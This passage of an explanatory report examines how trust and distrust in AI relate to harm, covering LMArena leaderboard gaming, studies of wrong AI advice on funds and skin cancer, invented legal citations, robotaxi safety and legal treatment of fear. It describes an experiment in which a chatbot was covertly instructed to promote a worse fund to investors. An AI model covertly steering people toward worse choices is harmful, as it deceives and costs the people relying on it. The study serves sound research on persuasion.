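With the worst adviser, the accuracy of uninformed participants fell by five points after they saw its guesses, while that of informed participants hardly changed. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss. Disclosure clearly affected reliance, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. The uninformed group finished at 26% and the informed group at 25%. The uninformed group had started higher, at about 31%, before either group knew anything about the AI. People with more correct guesses can lose more of them by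 switching, so some of the five-point drop may come from that chance advantage. The results for the 40% adviser are better evidence that disclosure improved accuracy, because informed participants finished six points ahead.

The five transcripts for the worst adviser also happened to be harder. Participants' own guesses were right 28% of the time on these, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. A bad adviser can do more damage on hard questions, where people have reason to want help.

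The labels in this experiment were unusually good, because "Right on one of these five" described exactly the questions participants faced and the researchers had no reason to exaggerate. The brother will find few labels like that. A company's published score usually comes from a standard test that may have little in common with his questions, and the company decides which scores to publish.

### How user votes become a leaderboard

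A public ranking, or leaderboard, seems to solve part of this problem, because someone other than the developer publishes the scores. One of the best known, Chatbot Arena, started in 2023 and later became LMArena. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the answer they prefer before learning which models they were.

The site converts the votes into scores in much the same way as chess federations rate players. It chooses the scores so that the difference between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

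chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them. A model that is only 10 points ahead should win about 51%, so a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two, even if the table puts them several places apart.

Because the models' names are hidden, voters can't simply favour a famous brand. They also vote without seeing how others have judged the same pair of answers, so the votes don't form a cascade. But like the raters who help to train chatbots, most visitors don't check the facts, so a model can gain points through style alone. The site has published rankings that adjust for length and formatting.

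Companies have also been able to influence the scores by choosing which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many versions of their models privately on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

This practice can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose a company enters ten versions whose true scores are all 1,300, and random variation in the votes typically moves each measured score by about 10 points. The highest of the ten will average about 1,315, and with 27 versions the highest will average about 1,320. A rival that enters one equally good model can expect 1,300. New votes after publication would gradually correct this error, but newspapers may have reported the ranking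 by then.

A company can also find out which style voters like and enter a version tuned for it. In April 2025, Meta announced that a Llama 4 model had taken second place on LMArena's leaderboard. This was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one the public could download. The public version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as LMArena understood it, and tightened its rules.

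Singh and colleagues recommended that the site stop companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many private versions each may test. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis and defended testing before release as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. This is a fair use of the votes if the published score belongs to the model that people can use. Even then, the brother would learn only which answers visitors preferred. To decide whether to ask a chatbot about his medicines, he would need to know how often its answers about medicines are right.

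## How misplaced trust in a wrong answer leads to harm

Someone who knew how often a chatbot is wrong about medicines still wouldn't know how often it harms people. Users notice some wrong answers and never act on others, and sometimes a pharmacist questions a combination of pills before anyone takes it. A wrong answer causes harm only when none of these people stops it.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

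Five things have to happen before a wrong answer harms the user who asked for it. The answer is wrong, she misses the mistake, she acts on it, nobody else catches it in time, and she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been. The chance that a single answer does harm is the product of five probabilities:

*P*(harm) = *P*(wrong) × *P*(missed | wrong) × *P*(acts | missed) × *P*(uncaught | acts) × *P*(loss | uncaught)

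The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that the teacher's daughter checks her mother's paperwork and would spot half of all wrong tax dates. She will probably spot fewer than half of the ones her mother missed, because a date that looked right to one careful reader is likely to look right to another. Using one half in the formula would therefore underestimate the harm.

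The table shows an example with invented numbers. People ask each of two chatbots, an older one and a more accurate newer one, 10,000 questions about tax deadlines.

| Step | Older chatbot | Answers remaining | Newer chatbot | Answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date is wrong | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 500 |
| The user misses the mistake | 30% | 300 | 90% | 450 |
| She acts on it | 80% | 240 | 80% | 360 |
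| Nobody else catches it in time | 50% | 120 | 50% | 180 |
| She pays a late fee she would otherwise have avoided | 50% | 60 | 50% | 90 |

The newer chatbot makes half as many mistakes but causes 90 late fees instead of 60, because the share of mistakes its users miss has tripled. They have seen it get so many dates right that they have almost stopped checking. Harm rises whenever the share of missed mistakes grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

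This effect has a limit, because people can't miss more than 100% of the mistakes. With the older chatbot, 3% of all answers contained a mistake that the user missed (10% × 30%). A chatbot that is wrong less than 3% of the time would do less harm per answer than the older one even if nobody checked it, as long as the later steps stayed the same. They might not, since people who trust a chatbot more may bring it more important questions. They may also ask more questions, which could increase the total harm even if the harm per answer falls.

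Figures for how much less people check a better system are hard to find. It is plausible that they check less, since *The Decision to Verify* found that people who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to open other websites. The mistakes that remain in a better system may also be harder to spot. Even so, the newer chatbot in the example could be better overall, because it gives the right date 500 more times and its users spend less time checking.

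### A chatbot that recommends the wrong fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth that measured how often people act on bad financial advice, and how often they would have made the same mistake without it. Participants set up a savings plan with six payments. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units to put into an index fund each time, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value.

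Which provider is better depends only on the size of the payments. Before any growth, someone who pays in 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first provider and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. Someone who pays in 50 keeps 43.7 with the first and 42.7 with the second. Market movements multiply both amounts by the same factor, so neither the market nor an investor's appetite for risk changes which provider is better for her.

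Some investors could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for help. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, without telling the investors. Without that instruction, the same model found the better fund 99% of the time when asked, so its bad advice came from the instruction rather than a lack of knowledge.

Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with advice.

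| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Participant who works as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, about 66 in 100 investors chose it. About 36 in 100 chose that fund with no advice at all, so the chatbot was responsible for the difference, about 29 in 100. When it promoted the better fund, it kept about 24 in 100 from choosing the worse one. If those effects held, a chatbot that recommended the better fund more than about 55% of the time would help more people than it hurt.

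Telling investors about a conflict of interest had no detectable effect on how readily they followed the chatbot, compared with other investors. Those using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus based on which fund they chose, but they didn't know which fund would trigger it.

Being able to choose correctly without advice didn't protect people much from bad advice. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of them may have understood less than the 87.7% suggests. The better fund for large payments had the lower management fee, and Greubel and colleagues point out that choosing the lowest management fee is a familiar rule of thumb. Investors who followed that rule without being able to explain it were probably easier to talk out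 of it.

Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so few people had much reason to work out which fund was better. Investors might be more careful with their own pensions, where a small difference in fees can add up to a large sum over 30 years. The comparison between human and AI advisers is also less certain for professionals than for lay people, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

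Investors who received bad advice were almost as satisfied as those who received good advice. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. The lower average includes the third of investors who rejected the bad advice, so those who followed it may have been more satisfied than the average suggests. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a firm to audit its chatbot, but they would prefer that firms compare the products themselves and block any recommendation of a fund that is worse in every outcome. That check could catch the mistake even if the customer never suspected one.

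### Following wrong medical advice

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people without medical training respond to AI advice about skin cancer. They showed 623 people 12 photographs each, half showing melanomas and half showing harmless moles. Participants judged every photograph with and without the help of an AI system that was right about ten of the 12. Some saw only the system's prediction and confidence level. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

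With the written explanations, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the bare prediction, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy with the explanations still rose by about 7.7 points overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7.

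That average counts all mistakes equally, even though a false alarm may mean a week of worry and a doctor's appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. An accuracy score like this therefore can't show whether the advice would make people healthier. Across the whole experiment, most of the improvement came from harmless moles, so the AI mainly spared people false alarms and did little to help them recognise cancer.

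GPT-4V was more likely to apply a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly there than to invent a symptom, which it rarely did. When it mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, its explanation described the mole's two halves as having different shapes, which is a standard warning sign. Someone without training would find it hard to dispute that explanation. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the study, adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

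Xu and colleagues also tested 153 family doctors, who benefited from correct advice and mostly resisted the wrong explanations. The doctors had a different and harder task, so the study doesn't measure exactly how much their training protected them. A little training may not be enough to protect people. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help them.

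People can also trust inaccurate medical answers when they have no other information. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on a health website and others from GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. Doctors had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them. The study measured only intentions, so we don't know how many people would have acted on them.

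### When the right advice doesn't get through

People can also make bad decisions with a chatbot's help even when they don't trust it too much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

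When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, significantly less often than a comparison group without a chatbot. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the comparison group.

Much of the information was lost between the scenario and the model, and again between the model and the user's final answer. The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and only seven of those users later added more. When the model did name a relevant condition, users still didn't list one in their final answer at least about half the time.

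Users had some excuse for ignoring a correct suggestion, because the models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were correct. The conditions that users finally listed were correct 39% of the time, only slightly more often. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

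Xu and colleagues' participants showed overtrust: they followed wrong advice because it sounded right. Most of the problems in the Oxford trial came from poor communication, though a few participants seemed to defer to the chatbot, including one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The two problems need different remedies. A warning to be more sceptical might have helped someone about to dismiss a melanoma, but it would not have helped a user who forgot to mention a stiff neck, and it could have made others even less likely to follow a correct suggestion.

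Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now more than two years old. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but the older ones could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. A newer model would help most by asking better questions, as a doctor does when a patient leaves something out. The participants were also healthy people reading about somebody else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to think clearly.

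### The man who replaced salt with bromide

These experiments stop before anyone gets hurt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a report by doctors in Seattle, describes a patient who was harmed. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he went to a hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was paranoid and hallucinating, and spent three weeks in hospital recovering from bromide poisoning.

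The case seems to include every step in the formula. The man missed the danger and acted on the advice every day for three months, and nobody stopped him. But the doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell how wrong the answer was. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and noted that context mattered, but it didn't give a specific health warning or ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may have received a reasonable answer to a different question, in which case both poor communication and misplaced trust led to his poisoning.

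### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these decisions. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered".

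Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, but professionals make the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search, so even someone who never opens a chatbot can rely on AI.

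In court, a user's misplaced trust often harms other people. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes an insurance dispute in Massachusetts in which a lawyer relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opposing side's legal costs. His clients lost their lawyer mid-case, although they may never have known that he used AI. The opposing side had to deal with citations to nonexistent decisions, and the payment may not cover the full expense.

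The formula needs a small change to cover such cases, because it leaves out the harm done by mistakes that somebody catches. A lawyer who can't find a case cited in court has to keep looking until she is sure it doesn't exist, and her client may be paying by the hour. An invented case that nobody catches could do more damage, since a judge might decide against someone because of it.

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI can harm a patient, and an accountant who accepts a wrong tax rule can harm a client. In an experiment with real rewards, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both the information available to them and their own judgement. This often hurt other participants as well as the person who took the advice. Third parties harmed this way may have no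 opinion of the AI, so asking its users whether they trust it would miss them.

### What case reports leave out

Like news stories, a list of cases shows that harm happens but not how often. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many court filings people prepared with AI, and nobody seems to know that. In a hypothetical example, 2,334 cases would be about one in 200 if there had been 500,000 such filings, but about one in 8,600 if there had been 20 million.

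The number of cases is uncertain too. Charlotin warns that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database doesn't track every fake citation or use of AI in court. It includes a case only if a court decision deals with the invented material, so it misses mistakes nobody noticed and those the parties quietly corrected. Other lists use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

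For the same reason, the falling numbers may not mean that harm is falling. Better models probably invent fewer cases, as Charlotin believes, and lawyers may have become more careful. But Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that "quietly hurt the client". A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one. If AI tools now make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, the database's numbers could fall while clients lose just as many cases.

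Error rates can't show how often wrong answers cause harm, because most errors may never lead to a loss. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. If every such error ended in a court decision, Charlotin's database would be far larger than it is. Lawyers must be catching or discarding many of these errors, but the error rate and the size of the database can't show how many others go unnoticed.

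Researchers can measure mistakes better where they can check every item. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Since the 111 million include references from other years, the estimate implies that at least one in about 750 references from 2025 was invented. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. This is a rate of mistakes that got into papers, not of harm to readers. Many invented references probably mislead nobody, though a few might send a reader looking for evidence that doesn't exist.

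Case reports also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The man who ate bromide had already decided to give up chloride, and he might have found the same idea on a website. Without a chatbot, someone who represented herself at an employment tribunal and cited a fake case might have found a real one, or she might have missed the deadline or never brought her claim. People whom a chatbot helped to win don't appear in Charlotin's database. To find out whether chatbots leave people who represent themselves worse off, researchers would have to compare those who used one with similar people who didn't, and look at who won as well as who cited fake cases.

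## When distrust costs people something, and when the law calls it an injury

Rejecting a chatbot's correct answer can harm someone, just as believing a wrong one can. If the retired teacher ignores her chatbot's correct warning about her medicines and falls ill, her distrust has helped cause the illness.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts, and that many people prefer the expert anyway. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one form of this reluctance "algorithm aversion." In one of their tasks, people forecast how well business students would do. They were paid for accuracy and could rely on either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than participants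 who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. *Human aversion?* (2025) describes the result as people punishing algorithms for errors that they forgive in humans.

Later experiments found limits to this aversion. In 2018, the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found instead that people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. People resist algorithms more when a decision seems to call for feeling, as dating advice does. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which reviews research on both aversion and appreciation, reports that aversion tends to be stronger among older people, women and experts in the field.

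These results conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst and his colleagues found aversion among people who had watched an algorithm fail, while Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who hadn't seen one fail. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which trust in an AI adviser started high and fell when feedback showed its errors.

Avoiding an algorithm leaves people worse off only when the algorithm is better than whatever they use instead. Some participants in Erlei and colleagues' experimental market, for example, earned less than they could have because they often chose not to use a system they knew was good. But someone who ignores an algorithm that is worse than her own judgement is better off, whatever her reason for ignoring it.

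### Bank customers and an AI adviser

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this reluctance at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers trained a model on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers rated a set of loans, first on their own and then after seeing the model's risk ratings.

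In October and November 2021, customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, once before and once after receiving advice. A lottery gave some of them the real proceeds of one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned customers to advice from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. Another group received the joint advice but was told only about the banker.

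The 87 customers in the main comparison were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker had worked on it, after allowing for differences between customers and loans. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when one wasn't.

The banker made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate, since both versions were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew that an AI had helped, so customers don't seem to have followed it because they thought two advisers were better than one. The banker's involvement had the largest effect on risky loans, raising agreement by 21 points. Yang and colleagues conclude from an online follow-up that the banker's involvement worked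 mainly through emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser.

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers whose advice involved a banker also ended up with about 45% more money, with nearly all of the gain coming from the riskier loans. The gain in euros was probably much smaller, because they analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives heavy weight to total losses. Suppose an investor gets €100 in 80 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other 20. If she cuts her total losses to ten cases, her average payoff rises by 12.5%, from €80 to €90, but the researchers' method would give a rise of about 59%.

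The estimate also rests on only four loans. The analysis adjusted separately for each distinct piece of advice, so it couldn't measure the effect of the banker's presence from the six loans on which the AI and the banker differed. If the other four borrowers had behaved differently, following the advice might have cost customers money.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow the same advice more readily when a human backs it, but much weaker evidence of how much their reluctance costs them. Some customers may also have wanted a banker's reassurance without distrusting the AI. That reassurance could harm customers if the AI's advice were bad, and Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result to unreliable systems.

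### Fear of robotaxis

Driverless taxis offer a larger test of whether distrust leaves people worse off, because crashes are easier to count than bad advice. Waymo, which runs the best-known service in the United States, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows how many cars per million miles were in a crash that injured someone, regardless of fault.

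| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rates are similar in all five cities, while the human rates vary more than threefold, so the 82% figure depends a good deal on the human rates. Those are harder to measure because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raised them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have been in about 74% fewer injury crashes.

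Most people are nonetheless uneasy about self-driving cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) reports that Britons are the most wary, with 73% uneasy. In the United States, 71% of adults told Pew in February that they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County doubt that robotaxis are safe, even though Waymo has driven 67 million miles there. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years and that malfunction was their most common worry about automated driving.

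On one reading, this fear gets people hurt. At Waymo's overall rates, a car on a five-mile trip has about 19 chances in a million of being in an injury crash if an average human is driving, and about three in a million if it is driverless. A passenger who always chose the human driver would be in about one extra injury crash every 65,000 trips. The added risk to her is tiny, but if people took a million such trips a week, about 15 more cars would be in injury crashes. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which compared introducing slightly safer cars early with waiting for much safer ones. In the model, introducing them early prevented more harm.

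Experience seems to reduce the fear of self-driving cars. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults, in which 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from nervous people avoiding the cars.

Alternatively, people may be sensibly cautious about a technology whose record covers only some of what it does. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and the cars haven't driven enough anywhere to show whether they cause fewer deaths. The average human driver is also too low a standard for some passengers, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many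 miles sober people drive.

Events in November 2026 supported the cautious reading for freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but they had not solved the problem. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

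Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and cars make the averages hard to interpret. Many of the 271 million miles came from versions no longer on the road. Chatbot users may likewise be judging a model that its developer has since replaced.

Both readings are partly right. On city streets in these five places, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong enough that someone who avoids them only for fear of a crash is probably making a mistake. There isn't yet enough data to know whether the same is true on freeways, and California had specific failures to act on. Most of the surveys predate the November incidents and asked about driverless cars in general, so they don't show which of these judgements people were making.

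Some people may avoid robotaxis for reasons unrelated to crashes. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons' greatest fear about the technology is job losses. A passenger who avoids robotaxis to support human drivers may fully accept Waymo's figures and consider a slightly riskier ride worth it.

### Can distrust itself be a harm?

Distrust may not change what a person does. The teacher might suspect the company of selling what she types but keep using its chatbot for letters and recipes, and lose no money or sleep over it. It is hard to find any harm in this case. People hold many negative expectations calmly, such as that the bus will be late, and some of those expectations are useful.

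But distrust can come with fear, which is unpleasant in itself. Someone who worries for months that a company has leaked her medical records has a worse few months, even if nobody ever misuses them. That is a loss on any view that counts how life feels to the person living it. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, by Puma, reports that six in ten American drivers are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Hardly any of them have to, so their fear is a much smaller burden than one they couldn't escape.

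People could be worse off for losing control even if they aren't afraid. Three in four respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in one wanted this as much as people who hadn't. Past riders were also about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport, so distrust alone can't explain their wish for control. An insurance customer may have a similar complaint if a program she can't question or avoid sets her premium, however accurate the program is.

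Philosophers disagree about the related question of whether exposure to a danger harms someone if the danger never materialises. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because people have an interest in being safe as well as in escaping injury. Stephen Perry has argued that a person who is exposed to a risk but not injured has lost nothing, unless fear or precautions made her life worse.

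Even when fear is a real loss, a court still has to determine who caused it. If the woman fears for her medical records because the company left its database open, the company harmed her. If a false news story caused her fear, the story harmed her instead. Her distress could be identical in both cases, so the court needs other evidence to decide who should pay.

### How US law treats fear

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US federal consumer protection agency, set out its policy on unfair business practices in a 1980 letter to two senators. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair".

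In the letter's notes, the commissioners allowed that emotional effects might count in an extreme case that also involved clear tangible injury, and compared this to a law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. They added that a small harm to many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. Congress wrote the three-part test into law in 1994. The think tank TechFreedom (2022), which wanted the agency to leave subjective harms out of new privacy rules, wrote that the agency had very rarely argued such harms in court.

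Under this policy, an AI company doesn't act unfairly merely because its users distrust it. Users would need to show a harm such as a late fee or a poisoning, and the company could still reply that they could have used another service. That reply would not work against someone whose insurer or employer chose the system for them.

People who bring their own lawsuits in federal court must also establish standing, by showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. Some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that people cannot create standing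 by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority compared those alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

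Most of the 6,332 may never have known about the alert, so they couldn't show that it had worried them. The majority noted that knowing about a risk might itself cause a person emotional harm, but declined to decide whether that harm would be enough for standing. American law on fear of AI is therefore less settled than the two cases may suggest. State courts also have their own rules on standing, and some are looser.

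### How EU courts treat fear

European judges have been more willing to compensate people for fear, though only after a company or agency has broken the law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" from a breach of its rules.

In a 2023 case, an Austrian man discovered that the postal service had used statistics to guess which political party he favoured. He said that this had upset him, made him lose confidence in the company and left him feeling exposed, and he asked for €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice held that a person must show actual damage, not just a breach of the rules, to get compensation. But it held that national courts may not reject a claim just because the damage is slight. It left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had suffered any damage.

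Later that year, the court went further in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen the data of several million people. It ruled that fear of future misuse can itself count as damage, but the national court has to check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances. In January 2024, the court applied that limit to a case about a German electronics shop that had handed one customer's paperwork to another. Staff got it back within about half an hour, and nobody seemed to have read it. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough to count as damage.

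The Bulgarian taxpayers might well have struggled in an American federal court, because they feared something that had not yet happened. But American and European judges both look for a basis for the fear outside the person's own mind. A European who distrusts a chatbot because she dislikes its maker has no claim under the privacy law, but she may have one if hackers steal her chats from the maker, even if her distrust is no stronger than before.

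### Lawsuits and official definitions

Well-known suits against AI developers have alleged injuries other than lost trust. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in 2025 over his suicide. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleged that it lost contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search answers. News publishers have alleged that developers copied their work.

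Companies have mainly used users' distrust as a defence in court. *Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an accused embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. In Germany, Google lost with a similar argument about its AI search answers. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Google argued that users knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court found that nothing had told readers the content might be unreliable. Besides the difference in law, the Georgia judge had evidence about one particular reader, while Google relied on a claim about users in general.

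Official definitions of an AI incident don't list loss of trust either. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act uses a similar list for the "serious incidents" that companies must report, but requires more severe harm, such as death or serious harm to health.

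Under these definitions, fear could qualify through its effects, for example if it made someone ill. A lawyer might also stretch "harm to communities" to cover a collapse of public trust, but that wording seems meant for something more tangible. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't. Three driverless cars entering a closed construction zone would probably be a hazard. The unease of 73% of Britons would be neither a hazard nor an incident, because it isn't something an AI system did.

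## How much a generic user's distrust says about harm

Even where the law doesn't treat distrust as an injury, distrust could still be a symptom of one. Suppose a stranger tells a pollster that she doesn't trust a certain chatbot, and we know nothing else about her. Her answer might raise, lower, or leave unchanged the probability that the chatbot does harm. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, lets us work out which, and by how much.

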